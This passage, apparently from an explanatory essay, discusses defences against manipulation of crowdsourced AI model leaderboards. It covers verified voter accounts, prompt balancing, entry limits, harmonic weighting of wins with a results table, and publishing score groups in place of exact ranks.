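Verified accounts let an operator check whether one person's votes nearly always help the same model. An honest voter's choices should sometimes help that model and sometimes hurt it. The operator should also stop people from viewing many pairs and voting only when their favourite model appears. But a company's employees could evade the check by each casting a few strategic votes among many honest ones. Requiring a login may also drive away casual users, who probably have the least stake in the result.

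Balancing prompts keeps extra questions of one kind from increasing that kind's influence on the score. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group equal weight, but this could backfire with small groups. If 40 languages share 100,000 votes equally, each language counts as 2,500 votes. In a language with only 20 real votes, each vote would count 125 times, so a handful of strategic votes could badly distort the score. Fixing each group's weight in advance according to ordinary use would be safer. The language with 20 votes would then have 0.02 percent of the total weight, even if someone added 10,000 prompts in it. Nobody has tested either version against people trying to get around it.

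Limits on entries are the simplest defence against copying and nomination. They also restrict honest developers with many different products, so an operator could allow one entry for each size or price range. Arena's current policy lets developers enter only their own foundation models, which the April version didn't require. This should make nomination harder, since a company can't enter copies of whichever outside model helps it most.

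Harmonic weighting changes the formula. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scoring counts every win equally, whereas this method gives more weight to wins by models that rank highly. Fleisig and colleagues weight each win by

(1 − β) + β ÷ (the winning model's rank)

where β sets the strength of the change. With β at 0.75, a win by the tenth-ranked model counts about a third as much as a win by the first. The table shows how far the best available nomination could raise a model.

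| β | Largest gain | Average gain | Agreement with the ordinary ranking (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly raises the average one. An operator who worries about many small manipulations might reasonably choose 0.5, which lowers both and changes the ranking less. Fleisig and colleagues tested the method only against nomination. Elections provide some encouraging evidence. The Pacific island of Nauru uses a harmonic version of Borda count, and Kiribati has used the ordinary one. Political scientists have found strategic voting and nomination in both countries, but these seem much less effective in Nauru.

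An operator can also make small advantages less valuable by publishing groups of models with similar scores instead of exact ranks, an option that Hays and colleagues mention. In September 2026 the top ten models were within 15 points of each other, so one group could have held them all. Developers just below a group's cutoff would still want a few extra points, but the rest would have less to gain from them.
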